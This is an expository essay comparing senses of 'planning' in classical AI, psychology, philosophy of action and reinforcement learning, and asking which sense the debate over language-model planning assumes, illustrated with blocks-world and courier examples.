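# What planning means in classical AI, cognitive psychology and the philosophy of action, and which meaning the language-model dispute assumes

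## What the word "planning" can refer to

Planning, in the broadest sense, is working out what to do before doing it, but different fields use the word for different things. In classical artificial intelligence, which works with explicit descriptions of situations and actions, planning means finding actions that lead from a known start to a goal. Cognitive psychologists use the word for a way people solve problems, by thinking ahead. Philosophers of action, who ask what it is to do something intentionally, often use it to mean committing oneself to a future course. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from reward which actions to take, planning means using a model of the environment to compute what an action would lead to before taking it.

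Since about 2022, researchers have also asked whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can plan. Their answers contradict each other, and it is not clear that they have all been looking for the same thing.

Hayes and Nash, writing about research on composition, found "planning" used so loosely that it often meant little more than thinking, with no clear line between a plan, planning and a goal. Discussing a theory that describes laws as plans, the legal philosopher Celano (2012) remarks in *Law, Plans and Practical Rationality* that the words "by themselves, do not say much" and get their content from the theory of action behind them. How common planning is also depends on the definition. According to Gulz (1991), in *The Planning of Action as a Cognitive and Biological Phenomenon*, planning is rare if it means a sophisticated skill that people acquire through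 instruction and use only for hard problems, but it covers almost everything people do if all goal-directed behaviour counts.

### Process, product, state and ability

Some of the confusion comes from ordinary speech rather than from academic fields. In everyday use, "plan" and "planning" can refer to a process of working out what to do, the product of that process, the state of having a plan, or the ability to make and hold plans.

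Gulz illustrates the process with a tourist who is soaked by a shower on the main square of a strange city and wants to get back to the hotel. Rose Street leads there, though it starts off in the wrong direction. Going straight on might be shorter, but the tourist does not know that area well and it is full of dead ends. Before setting off, the tourist decides to take Rose Street, with a short cut through a playground. Gulz generalises from such cases that to plan is to represent a starting situation and a goal, and to generate a partially ordered set of instructions to oneself for getting from the first to the second, accepting some candidate actions and rejecting others. In a partially ordered set, some steps must come before others and the rest can come in any order. An instruction may name an action, such as turning left at the square, or only a subgoal, such as getting over the wall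 somehow. The computer scientists Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, in their textbook on acting, planning and learning, describe the process as prediction plus search. A model predicts what may happen after certain actions, and the planner searches through the alternatives.

The process results in a product, such as the tourist's route. Ghallab and colleagues call this product a "plan", an organised set of actions that may lead to the goal. The tourist can write the route down, and a stranger can copy it or find a mistake in it.

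"Plan" can also refer to the state of a person who has one. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) reserves the word for what an agent has adopted, and uses "plans-as-recipes" for what the agent merely knows about. Its example is a woman who plans to attend a meeting at a certain hour. She has to think about how to get there in time, stops considering options that would make her miss it, and can usually take her attendance for granted in the rest of her reasoning. Horton and Hirst (1993) report a shorter version from Martha Pollack, who defines a plan as a set of mental attitudes towards a structured object. The legal theorist Scott Shapiro uses the word for the object instead. Celano's *What Can Plans Do for Legal Theory?* quotes him: "Intentions are not plans, but rather take plans as their objects." A plan as recipe is a description of steps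 that nobody need intend to carry out. Someone has a plan as attitude when they intend the steps and believe they will work.

"Planning" can refer to an ability, which a planner has even when asleep. Gulz breaks this ability into three capacities: representing situations that do not yet exist, representing and evaluating one's own possible actions (including what they require and what they change), and doing both without immediately acting on them. An ability can't be observed directly. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, borrow a distinction from cognitive science between performance, which is how well a system does on a task, and competence, the underlying capacity. A system can do well because of a shallow regularity in the test, or badly because of an obstacle unrelated to the capacity, so a score is at best revisable evidence of competence.

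A guidebook shows that these can occur separately. Suppose it describes a walk that starts at the cathedral, crosses the square and follows the river to the museum. The book contains a plan, but if every copy is still in the warehouse and no one intends to take the walk, nobody has that plan. If a visitor then buys a copy and decides to do the walk that afternoon, the visitor has a plan, although somebody else worked it out.

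*What Can Plans Do for Legal Theory?* examines a similar case from Shapiro, set in a restaurant kitchen. A head chef orders a sous-chef to do something. The sous-chef, who accepts the hierarchy, adopts the content of the order as his own plan and revises his other plans to fit. Celano insists that this acceptance is necessary, because other people cannot give me a plan at will, and theirs becomes mine when I adopt it. For Shapiro, whether I have a plan to go to the shop today depends on whether I have adopted one and not yet dropped it, however foolish the trip may be.

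A person can also go through the process of planning without ending up with a plan. Gulz gives the example of Anita, whose friend has taken a bus to a restaurant in another village on the last evening of a holiday. Anita considers following on a later bus, just to eat and leave straight afterwards, but decides it is hardly worth the effort. She has arrived at a workable idea through planning, but she does not have a plan to go.

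Authors who mix these meanings can seem to disagree more than they do. Gulz counts something as a plan only if the planner generated and tested it before acting, which excludes a ready-made programme of action learned from instruction. By that standard, the visitor who simply follows the printed walk is not acting on a plan. For Bratman and colleagues, the visitor does have a plan, having adopted the walk, because they define plans by their role in an agent's later reasoning rather than by their origin. Both definitions are useful, but evidence that someone is following a plan in Bratman's sense is not evidence that the person worked it out.

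It is also unclear what following a plan involves. Agre and Chapman (1988), in *What are plans for?*, contrast two views. In the first, a plan is a program, and using it means executing an effective procedure that fixes each step. In the second, a plan is a communication, and using it is like following instructions in ordinary language. A guidebook's instruction to "follow the river" fits the second view better, because it leaves the walker to work out what to do where the path is under water.

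### A courier and four questions

A courier must take a parcel from a depot to a customer across a river. The short route uses a bridge in town, and the longer one follows a ring road that crosses the river further out.

The process of planning is the courier's comparison of the two routes, the bridge and the ring road, on a map at the depot. The product is the resulting list of turns. Once the courier has settled on the bridge, the state of having a plan consists in no longer thinking about the ring road and telling the customer when to expect the parcel. The ability is what would let the same courier find a way to a different customer tomorrow.

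An observer watching the van cannot tell which of these are present. A courier who has driven over the bridge every morning for ten years may compare nothing. Gulz calls such behaviour a routine, a fixed sequence triggered by familiar circumstances, and uses the wasp *Sphex* to show how purposeful a routine can look. The wasp drags a paralysed cricket to the threshold of her burrow, goes in to inspect it, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside, where it will feed her young. If someone moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, the wasp brings it back to the threshold and inspects the burrow again, and she may do so over and over. The human case is less clear-cut, since Gulz allows that a person may fall back on a more flexible programme when a habit breaks down. Still, an orderly drive to the customer is weak evidence of planning unless something unusual happens on the way.

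To compare conceptions of planning that share little beyond the word, it is useful to put the same four questions to each.

To plan a delivery, the courier needs a starting point, a destination and some knowledge of the roads. It is less clear whether the courier must also have already decided to deliver the parcel. In Bratman's account, an intention comes first and planning fills in the means, as when a courier promises the delivery and then looks at the map. *Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026), a conference abstract that argues from reinforcement learning, rejects this order. It defines planning as simulating the outcomes of future decisions with a model of the environment. Since the simulation covers both the steps and their outcomes, planning selects means and ends together, and an intention forms no earlier than the planning. A courier who checks both routes before agreeing to take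 the job fits this description fairly well.

Something has to connect the courier's knowledge to a course of action. It could be, for example, a search through combinations of roads, an imagined drive along each route, or a decision that settles which route to take. One person can do all three together, which is partly why the meaning of "planning" shifts so easily from one to another.

A courier's planning might produce a fixed list of turns, a rule that also covers a closed bridge, or a firm intention with the details left for later.

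Accounts of planning differ most on what counts as failure. Suppose the courier reaches the bridge and finds it closed. If the map at the depot already marked the closure, the list of turns was defective from the start. If nothing gave any sign of it, the plan has failed, but the planning may have been faultless. Ghallab and colleagues expect plans to fail in open settings, where events are hard to predict, and hold that a well-designed system replans as it goes. Bratman and colleagues draw attention to faults that no map would show. A courier who plans to be at the customer's door at noon and also across town at noon has inconsistent plans, even if each route is perfect. A courier who plans to deliver today but lets the day pass without settling how to cross the river violates what they call means-end coherence, the demand to fill in a plan with the necessary means in time. In both cases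 the planning is defective, even if the parcel still arrives because the noon appointment falls through or a colleague happens to be driving that way.

### Language models and the dispute about them

We need a few technical terms to ask the four questions of a language model. A language model is an artificial neural network, which consists of layers of simple connected units and learns a task from data instead of following a programmer's rules. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and in its basic training it learns to predict the next token of a text. One run of the text through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it gives a probability for each possible next token. To write a sentence, the model adds a token, runs the longer text through the network, adds another, and so on.

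A language model only ever produces the next token, but it does not follow that it cannot plan. Millière and Buckner call this kind of inference the redescription fallacy. The objective a model was trained on does not fully describe what the model does, and most models in use have had further training for other purposes. Finding out whether the tenth word of an answer in any sense settles the fiftieth requires examining the trained network.

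Many advanced models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which is called chain of thought. This lets them solve problems that have too many dependent steps for a single forward pass. But the written reasoning is an uncertain guide to how the model reached its answer. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that its content and validity can have surprisingly little to do with whether the answer is correct. So when a model writes a plan in its reasoning, anyone can read the product, but the process behind it remains open to question. In this literature, an agent is a language model connected to tools, databases or other software so that it can take actions and receive the results.

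Researchers look inside the network in two main ways. They train a probe, a simple classifier, to read a piece of information from the network's internal activity, or they intervene, changing that activity to see whether the behaviour changes with it. Researchers have used both methods on Othello-GPT, a small network that learned the board game Othello only from transcripts of moves. Probes could read the state of the board from its activity, which showed that the information was present but not whether the network used it. Researchers then altered the activity to flip a square on the internal board, and the predicted moves changed to suit the altered position. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) applies the same distinction to planning in language models. A probe can detect "planning-compatible representations", but establishing a causally active planning site takes an intervention. An intervention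 can show that a network uses a representation without showing that it plans. Othello-GPT uses a representation of the board, yet Millière and Buckner find no evidence that it plays out sequences of future moves. It may instead have learned a very good policy, a rule that gives a move for every position.

The planning abilities of language models "remain contested", according to *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026). On the sceptical side, *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) reports that the four models it examined ignored the conditions under which actions are possible and usually missed the goal. Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues favour having models propose plans and separate programs check them. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, found that the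 newest models overturn the earlier negative results and now compete with the best dedicated planning programs. Other researchers look for plans inside the network. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, report internal representations of a word that the model has yet to write, which cause it to write that word and shape the text leading up to it. Planning may not even be a single ability, since *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) distinguishes judging what one action requires and changes from judging what a series of actions can reach. For example, a courier might know that a van cannot cross a closed bridge and still fail to see that the ring road leads to the customer.

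## Classical AI and the search for actions that reach a goal

Researchers in classical AI define a planning problem exactly, so that anyone can check whether a program has solved it. The definition does not specify how a person or a program finds the solution.

### The planning problem

Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want researchers who work on planning with language models to adopt the standards of the older planning field. The formal problem they start from has six parts:

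- S, a finite set of states, each of which is one way the world could be
- s₀, the start state
- S_G, the set of goal states
- A, the set of actions, only some of which are applicable in any given state
- f, the transition function, which gives exactly one next state f(a, s) for each action a that is applicable in state s
- c, the cost of each action, which is never negative

A plan solves the problem if its first action is applicable in s₀, each later action is applicable in the state that the previous one leads to, and the final state is in S_G. For a plan with two actions, s₁ = f(a₁, s₀) and s₂ = f(a₂, s₁), and s₂ must be in S_G. For a courier, each state could record where the van and parcel are. Driving along a road would be an action, applicable only when the van is at one end of that road, and its cost could be the minutes it takes.

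This definition depends on strong assumptions, which Nau (2025) lists in *Deterministic Representation and Acting*. The world is finite and changes only when its single actor acts. Actions happen one at a time, each has a single predictable result, and the actor always knows the current state. Under these conditions a fixed list of actions is enough, because the actor would learn nothing new by observing the world while carrying them out. Nau grants that most real settings break these assumptions, but the model can still be useful if its errors are rare and do little harm. The model does not cover a bridge that closes without warning, for example, and worlds with chance or hidden facts need plans of a different form. Katz and colleagues also exclude tasks whose states or goals are vague, until someone finds a well-defined version.

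### Actions in STRIPS

The standard example is the blocks world, in which blocks stand on a table or on each other and an actor moves them one at a time. The actor can move a block only if it is "clear", meaning that nothing is on top of it. In *Blocks World*, Slaney and Thiébaux call the blocks world by far the most frequent example in writing on AI planning since the 1960s, though it has little practical importance.

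Even this toy world has too many states to list every transition in a table. Three blocks can be arranged in 13 ways, ten in 58,941,091, and eighteen in more than 588 quadrillion (Helmert 2026, *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*).

Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, found a compact way to describe such worlds. STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, was a program for a robot that moved between rooms and pushed boxes, and its name now also refers to the notation it used. In the simple version that became standard, a state is a set of facts, and an action has three parts. Its preconditions are the facts that must hold before the action is possible. The delete list contains the facts that the action makes false, and the add list contains those it makes true. If all the preconditions of action a are in state s, the next state is

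s′ = (s − Delete(a)) ∪ Add(a)

The program gets the new state by removing the facts on the delete list, then adding those on the add list. All other facts stay the same.

An earlier system by Cordell Green treated planning as proving a theorem, and it needed separate axioms for everything an action leaves unchanged. If the robot moved, the system might have to prove that a box on the other side of the room was still there. Researchers call this difficulty the frame problem. Nilsson and Fikes avoided much of the work this required by listing only what each action changes.

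These three actions are enough for the example that follows:

| Action | Preconditions | Delete list | Add list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move C from A to the table | C on A, C clear | C on A | C on table, A clear |
| Move B from the table onto C | B on table, B clear, C clear | B on table, C clear | B on C |
| Move A from the table onto B | A on table, A clear, B clear | A on table, B clear | A on B |

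Later planning programs used several incompatible notations, which made them hard to compare. In 1998, when the International Planning Competition began, the field adopted a common one, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL description has a domain file, which defines the kinds of facts and the actions with each action's preconditions and effects, and a problem file, which lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. The same domain file for the blocks world can be used for any number of blocks in any arrangement.

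### Three blocks and two subgoals

Suppose C is on A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. Allen Brown devised this problem and Gerald Sussman made it famous, so it became known as the Sussman anomaly.

A forward search starts from the given arrangement and tries the possible moves. C can go to the table or onto B, or B can go onto C, which gives three new arrangements. A second move reaches five more, and a third reaches the remaining four, one of which is the goal. The shortest plan is to move C to the table, B onto C and A onto B. Without a check for repeated states, a program could also move C to the table and back again forever. *State-Space Planning*, a draft textbook chapter, gives a similar case of a robot shuttling between two places. A program can avoid such loops by abandoning any path that returns to an earlier state.

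A backward search begins with the goal and asks which action could have come last. That action must add something the goal requires and delete nothing it requires. The program then takes the goal g, removes what the action would add, and puts in the action's preconditions:

g′ = (g − Add(a)) ∪ Pre(a)

If the last action is moving A onto B, the new goal is that B is on C, A is on the table, and A and B are both clear. Stepping back over the move of B onto C leaves all three blocks clear, with A and B on the table. Stepping back over the move of C to the table leaves C on A, with B and C clear and A and B on the table, which is the starting state. The program has found the same three moves in reverse order.

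It could also have gone wrong at the first step by choosing to move B onto C as the last action. The new goal would then have required A to be on B and B to be clear, which is impossible. Katz and colleagues warn that searching backward creates spurious states, some contradictory like this one and others merely unreachable from the initial state.

The problem is famous because the obvious approach, achieving one of the goal's two parts and then the other, fails on it. In *AI Planning*, Hendler, Tate and Drummond (1990) call the idea behind this approach the linearity assumption, and Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, show that it fails in either order. To get A onto B first, the actor moves C to the table and A onto B, but then B cannot move onto C until A comes off again. To get B onto C first takes a single move, but it leaves A under two blocks, and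 B has to come off again to free it.

STRIPS worked on one subgoal at a time. *State-Space Planning* applies this method to an example in which a crane must put container A on B and B on C. Each move takes two actions, picking a container up and putting it down. The shortest plans the method can find take ten actions, because they put A on B, take it off, put B on C and then put A on B again. Six actions are enough if the plan interleaves the steps for the two subgoals. It starts on the first subgoal by clearing A, then puts B on C, and then puts A on B.

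### Soundness, completeness and difficulty

A planner is sound if every plan it returns is valid, and complete if it returns a plan whenever one exists. Neither property implies the other. A program that never returns a plan is sound, because it never returns an invalid one, but it is not complete.

Forward search can be both sound and complete. *State-Space Planning* proves that it is sound by showing that the state the program has reached is always the one its actions so far would produce, so if that state satisfies the goal, the actions are a valid plan. Forward search is complete because every valid plan corresponds to a series of choices the search could make, provided that the program eventually tries them all and does not get stuck in a loop.

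Planners also differ in how good a plan has to be. In satisficing planning any valid plan will do, though lower-cost plans are better, while optimal planning requires a plan with the lowest possible total cost. If cost is measured as travel time, a courier who takes the ring road when the bridge is quicker has a valid plan but not an optimal one.

The difference can be large even with blocks. Gupta and Nau show that the blocks world is hard because of what they call deadlocks, not because of cases like the famous Sussman anomaly. A simple procedure solves the anomaly in three moves by putting a block straight in its final place whenever it can, and otherwise putting a misplaced block on the table. To see a deadlock, suppose A is on C and B is on D, and the goal is to have A on D and B on C. Neither block can go to its final place until the other moves, so one of them has to wait on the table.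 With one deadlock, either choice works. With many overlapping ones, the planner has to find the smallest set of blocks that frees all the others. In one of their examples with 13 blocks, moving block J to the table resolves three deadlocks at once, more than any other move. Yet every plan that includes this move takes at least 16 moves, while a plan without it takes only 15.

Finding the shortest plan in the blocks world is NP-hard, so a fast general method for it would also give fast methods for a large family of problems for which none has been found in decades of research. Planning in general is harder still. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has a solution is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed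 power of the length of the problem's description, however long the computation takes. A PSPACE-complete problem belongs to this class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. No known method solves all such problems in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists do not expect to find one.

Planning is difficult because a short description can define a very large problem. A hundred facts, each true or false, allow about 10³⁰ states. Plans can also be very long. Gupta and Nau point out that the blocks world includes the Towers of Hanoi if blocks differ in size and the table has limited room. Solving that puzzle with 20 discs takes more than a million moves.

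PSPACE-hardness describes the worst case over all possible problems, so a particular problem may still be easy. It also applies to finding a plan, whereas checking a proposed plan is quick, since a program only has to apply the actions in order and see whether the goal holds at the end. But checking that a plan is optimal requires ruling out every better one, which Katz and colleagues note is itself PSPACE-complete.

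### From STRIPS to heuristic search

The field has largely developed by finding ways to avoid examining most of the possibilities. STRIPS compared the current state with the goal and searched for actions that would reduce the difference, a strategy it took from Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver. If such an action was not yet applicable, its preconditions became the next subgoals. To keep the search small, STRIPS worked only on the preconditions of the action it had most recently chosen. Once those held, it committed to the action and did not backtrack on that choice.

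These restrictions made STRIPS incomplete. *State-Space Planning* gives the example of swapping the values of two variables, which every beginner in programming learns to do. Suppose the first variable holds 3, the second holds 5, and a third is spare. The solution is to save the 3 in the spare variable before overwriting it. STRIPS immediately tries to achieve one of the goals by copying the 5 into the first variable, which erases the 3, and no action can bring it back. The program was still sound, since any plan it returned would work.

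From the mid-1970s, planners such as Earl Sacerdoti's NOAH searched through unfinished plans instead of states of the world, and put two steps in order only when they found a reason to. For the three blocks, such a planner starts with the moves that the subgoals call for, in no particular order. It then uses the interference that defeated the one-at-a-time approach to order them. C has to be clear to come off A, and moving B onto C would cover it, so C must go to the table first. B has to be clear to go onto C, and moving A onto B would cover it, so A must move last.

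Partial-order planning, as this is known, lets an agent leave the order of some steps open until it acts. Pollock (1998), in *The Logical Foundations of Goal-Regression Planning in Autonomous Agents*, gives the example of baking bread. The baker has to turn on the oven and fetch the flour, but the plan need not settle which comes first. A baker who is already standing next to the oven can start by turning it on.

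In the 1990s, researchers returned to searching through states. Earlier researchers had tried to steer a forward search with a heuristic, an estimate of how far a state is from the goal. But Hendler and colleagues reported in 1990 that good estimates had proved hard to design and that the searches usually grew exponentially. Later programs derived the estimate automatically from the problem description, and forward search with such heuristics is now the most popular approach, according to Katz and colleagues.

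The Sussman anomaly shows how a heuristic can reduce search. One heuristic counts the blocks that are not yet in their final position, where a block's position includes everything underneath it. A move can put at most one block in its final position, so this count never overestimates the number of moves remaining. The A* algorithm always continues from the state with the lowest sum of moves already made and estimated moves remaining. At the start all three blocks are misplaced. Moving C to the table leaves two misplaced, for a sum of 1 + 2 = 3, while each of the other two opening moves leaves three, for a sum of 4. A* therefore continues from the state with C on the table. The same calculation then selects moving B onto C, and the next move reaches the goal. A* has explored onward from only three of the 13 arrangements, and because the estimate is never too high, the plan it finds is guaranteed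 to be as short as possible.

### A problem and its answer

Forward search visits possible future states in the order in which they would occur, and backward search works in the reverse order. A partial-order planner may never represent a complete state. SAT-plan, an approach from the 1990s, translates the problem into a logical formula and passes it to a solver that has no built-in representation of actions or time. All of these are planners in the classical sense, and if they return the same three moves, their answers are equally correct. The definition specifies the input and the required output. A planner fails if it returns an invalid plan, or no plan when one exists.

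In a foreword to *Readings in Planning*, a collection edited by Allen, Hendler and Tate, Nils Nilsson recalls that early AI researchers originally used "planning" for a method people use on hard problems, in which they simplify the problem, solve the simpler version, and use that solution as a guide to the original. Around 1970, Nilsson's group began using "plan" in its ordinary English sense of a detailed programme of action, which a person can write down and check.

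What a classical planner returns is a plan as recipe, and nothing in the classical definition requires anyone to adopt it.

### Put everything on the table, then build

In the blocks world, one rule solves every solvable instance by putting every block on the table and then building the goal's towers from the bottom up. Katz and colleagues use it as an example of a generalized policy, a single rule that solves all problems of a certain kind without search.

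The rule solves the Sussman anomaly with the shortest possible plan, moving C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. On other problems it can be wasteful. If the goal is only to move the top block of a ten-block tower to the table and leave the other nine as they are, one move is enough, but the rule takes nine moves to dismantle the tower and eight to restack the nine blocks.

But the rule is fast, and it never moves a block more than twice. Slaney and Thiébaux's *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world* examines more refined methods of this kind, which produce plans close to the shortest. Their programs handled ten thousand blocks in a second. Lipovetzky points out, however, that general planning programs may search extensively even when they only have to stack blocks from the table into a single tower.

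There is a good case that a system following the rule meets the classical definition of planning. Given any solvable problem in the blocks world, it returns a valid sequence of actions, so it is sound and complete there. It can list all the actions before anyone moves a block, by reading the starting towers from top to bottom and the goal towers from bottom to top. Gupta and Nau call their simple procedure a planning algorithm, although it never compares one future with another, and the study of such rules is called generalized planning.

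The case against calling this rule planning is that it involves neither thinking about consequences nor searching. Nilsson considers the essential part of planning to be thinking about the consequences of actions before having to experience them, and Hendler and colleagues call planning "essentially a search problem". The rule doesn't work out what would happen if B went onto C too early, because it never reaches a position where that matters. Someone did have to think about consequences to see that the rule always works, but they did so once, in advance, for every problem the system will meet.

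The rule and a general planner differ in practice when the problem changes. If the table has room for only three towers and there are more than three blocks, the rule's first instruction is impossible to follow. Gupta and Nau show that finding some plan is still easy in this version, but it takes a different procedure, which a system with only the old rule cannot supply. A general planner needs only a new description of the problem. This fits the aim that Katz and colleagues set for the field, to build software that can solve a planning problem it has never seen before.

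Nilsson and Fikes had already granted in 1970 that many problems need no search and that people can write special programs for them. They suggested including these programs among the actions available to a planner, which could then search for ways to chain them together and solve harder problems. A rule such as "put everything on the table" would be a single step in a longer plan.

Both sides can agree about everything the system does and still disagree about whether it is planning, because one side says it is on the basis of its answers and the other says it isn't on the basis of how it arrives at them. The classical definition doesn't settle the disagreement, since it was written to assess answers. Correct plans in the blocks world are still weak evidence of search or foresight, whether they come from a ten-line program or a language model. Consistently finding the shortest plans for large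 problems full of deadlocks would be better evidence, because no known simple rule does that.

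## Action sequences and policies as the product of planning

A fixed list of actions solves a classical planning problem, but it may not work when the starting state is uncertain or an action can have several results. Researchers have defined other kinds of plan for agents that know less.

### From a fixed sequence to a policy

An open-loop plan is a fixed sequence of actions that an agent carries out without checking how the world responds. Kaelbling (1987), in *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems*, accepts such plans for simple tasks in carefully engineered settings. Otherwise, a robot has to check that its actions are having their intended effects.

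A conformant plan is also a fixed sequence, but it reaches the goal from every state the agent might start in. If B is the set of possible starting states, each action must be applicable and the final state must be a goal state, whichever member of B is the true one. Suppose a robot without sensors is somewhere in a corridor ten squares long, and moving into an end wall leaves it where it is. Nine moves to the left bring it to the left end from any square, so it doesn't need to find out where it started.

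A contingent plan is a tree instead of a list of actions, because at certain points the agent's next action depends on what it observes. Every path through the tree must end at the goal. The agent must also be able to make these observations, since a branch for a shut bridge is useless to a courier who cannot tell whether the bridge is shut.

A policy is a function π from states to actions that covers every situation the agent may meet. The agent observes the state s, does π(s), and observes again. Policies can handle some cases that a finite tree cannot. If a customer hears the doorbell only half the time, a contingent plan with a branch for each unanswered ring would need infinitely many branches, but a policy needs only the rule "if nobody has come, ring again".

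These kinds of plan are closer to classical planning than they may seem. Katz and colleagues point out that researchers can translate several of the richer problems, including conformant ones, into classical problems, which an ordinary planner can solve.

### The courier and the shut bridge

Suppose the bridge is 5 minutes from the depot, and it takes another 5 minutes to cross it and deliver the parcel. The ring road takes 25 minutes from the depot. On 30% of days the bridge is shut all day, and the courier finds out only on arrival.

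The sequence "drive to the bridge, cross, deliver" takes 10 minutes but fails on 30% of days. The ring-road sequence is conformant, since it works whether or not the bridge is open, and it always takes 25 minutes. The courier could also try the bridge and turn back if it is shut. On a bad day this means 5 minutes to the bridge, 5 back and 25 on the ring road, or 35 in all. The average is

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 35 = 17.5 minutes

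If the probability of a closure is p, the average becomes 10 + 25p minutes. It reaches 25 minutes when p is 0.6, and above that the courier does better to take the ring road from the start. But the average may not be what matters. If the customer needs the parcel within half an hour, a courier who takes the ring road always arrives in time, while one who tries the bridge first is late on 30% of days. Knowing in advance whether the bridge is closed also has value. A courier who could phone ahead before choosing a road would average 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 25 = 14.5 minutes, so the call is worth making if it takes less than three minutes.

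The general form of this calculation uses a Markov decision process, which replaces the single predictable result of each action with probabilities. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a cost c(s, a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and the action, and not on how the agent got there. Let V(s) be the lowest average cost of reaching the goal from state s. It is zero at the goal, and everywhere else it satisfies the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

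V(s) = minₐ [ c(s, a) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The cost of a state is the minimum, over the available actions, of the action's cost plus the average cost of the states it can lead to. An optimal policy chooses an action that achieves this minimum in each state. Reinforcement learning usually maximizes rewards instead of minimizing costs, and discounts later rewards so that they count for less.

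The courier's problem is small enough to solve by working back from the customer. At the open bridge, V is 5. At the depot, once the courier knows the bridge is shut, V is 25, so at the shut bridge it is 5 + 25 = 30. At the depot in the morning, the expected total is 25 by the ring road and 5 + 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 30 = 17.5 by the bridge. The best policy starts with the bridge because its expected total is lower.

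The depot counts as two states in this calculation because the state has to include what the courier has learned. A rule that depended only on location would send the courier back and forth between the depot and the shut bridge indefinitely.

### Replanning

A full policy specifies actions for many situations that never arise. An agent that replans makes a single sequence of actions, begins to carry it out, and checks whether the world still fits the plan. If it does not, the agent makes a new sequence from its current state. Replanning falls between a fixed sequence and a full policy, because the agent responds to events but works out each response only when it needs one. A courier who sets off for the bridge and takes out the map only on finding it shut does exactly what the best policy prescribes, without having to think about the ring road on the 70% of days when the bridge is open.

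The two give different results when the first plan is likely to fail. If the bridge were shut on 80% of days, a courier who always assumed open roads and replanned at the barrier would average 30 minutes, five more than the ring road takes. Replanning also comes too late if the courier cannot undo a step, for example if the approach to the bridge has no room to turn round.

Plans can fail because the planner has false beliefs, but Pollock, in *Planning Agents*, thinks they fail much more often because the planner's beliefs are incomplete. His plan for feeding his cat is to open a can, put the food in a bowl and set it in front of the cat. The plan won't work if the cat is chasing a mouse, comatose or frightened by the dishwasher, and the list of exceptions is endless. People therefore look for plans that are likely to succeed, rather than guaranteed to, and monitor their progress.

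Agre and Chapman find replanning too passive. They compare it to driving a car and changing direction only after hitting something. An agent that replans only when its plan breaks down will also miss opportunities. If it is going to the kitchen for a pen, a closed kitchen door will make it replan, but a pen on a desk just outside will not. It can also miss problems, since a list of preconditions might not rule out putting trousers on over shoes. To recognise whenever it no longer made sense to continue, the part of the system that executes the plan would need to be about as intelligent as the planner. This is a serious objection to a system with an intelligent planner and a simple executor. It is a weaker objection to a system that reconsiders its plan at every step, which takes a lot of computation but is possible in a small enough problem.

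### Universal plans and their size

In the late 1980s, researchers argued about whether all planning should be done in advance. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, described a planner that receives a goal but no starting state. Since it cannot assume one course of events, it works out a reaction to each situation it anticipates. Schoppers called the result a universal plan. The plan specifies which facts the robot must monitor at each moment, and the robot's actions depend on what happens in the world.

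Ginsberg's *Universal Planning* defines a universal plan as any function from possible situations to actions that the agent can execute immediately, and argues that such functions are usually too large to write down. An agent with n on/off sensors has 2ⁿ possible situations. Even if it only has to decide whether to act in each one, there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ universal plans. Ginsberg compared this with the number of single-output circuits that can be built from g simple logic gates, which is at most 16ᵍ(g + n)²ᵍ⁺¹. With 20 sensors and 1,000 gates, that is about 2²⁴⁰⁰⁰ circuits for 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ plans, so nearly all the plans need a far larger circuit. Ginsberg estimated that the number of gates they need grows on the order of 2ⁿ.

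In Ginsberg's example, an agent has to stack nine lettered blocks so that they spell "fruitcake". There are more than 9! = 362,880 arrangements, and each needs an entry. Nilsson had built a universal plan for this task, but he did so by adding sensors designed for it, such as one that detects how much of the word is already in place.

Schoppers had imagined a baby who wanders about and knocks the blocks over. Ginsberg also argued that if the baby keeps moving the first block while the builder fetches the second, the builder won't keep replacing it forever, but might carry both blocks at once or shut the baby in the bathroom. Which is best depends on many facts besides the positions of the blocks, including whose baby it is. Ginsberg objected to preparing for everything and then having no way to think again, but not to preparing for all the reasonably likely contingencies.

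Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that the counting argument would equally show that vision is impossible, since the number of images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. The argument applies to arbitrary functions, but real tasks have structure that a small circuit can exploit. To show this, Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead in a day. It copies a stack of blocks in a problem with 45 blocks and about 10⁵⁶ arrangements, and the circuit that makes its decisions has 152 gates.

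Blockhead keeps a few markers on the scene. One marks the block it is copying, and others help it find a block with the same letter and the top of any pile above that block. It moves the pile to the table one block at a time, adds the matching block to the copy, and moves the first marker up. It doesn't need to identify the blocks that were in the way, so the same action works in many arrangements. The markers also serve as memory, so Blockhead can act differently in two situations that look the same, as the courier has to at the depot.

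This answers Ginsberg's example, but not the whole argument. Blockhead relies partly on its visual system, which read the blocks' positions directly from the simulation. Chapman defends these visual operations as general ones that people also have, except for reading letters, which could have been replaced with colours. A more important limit is that Blockhead doesn't have to build the stack in the fewest moves. Like the rule that puts everything on the table first, it solves a problem that is easy once someone has found a method that works.

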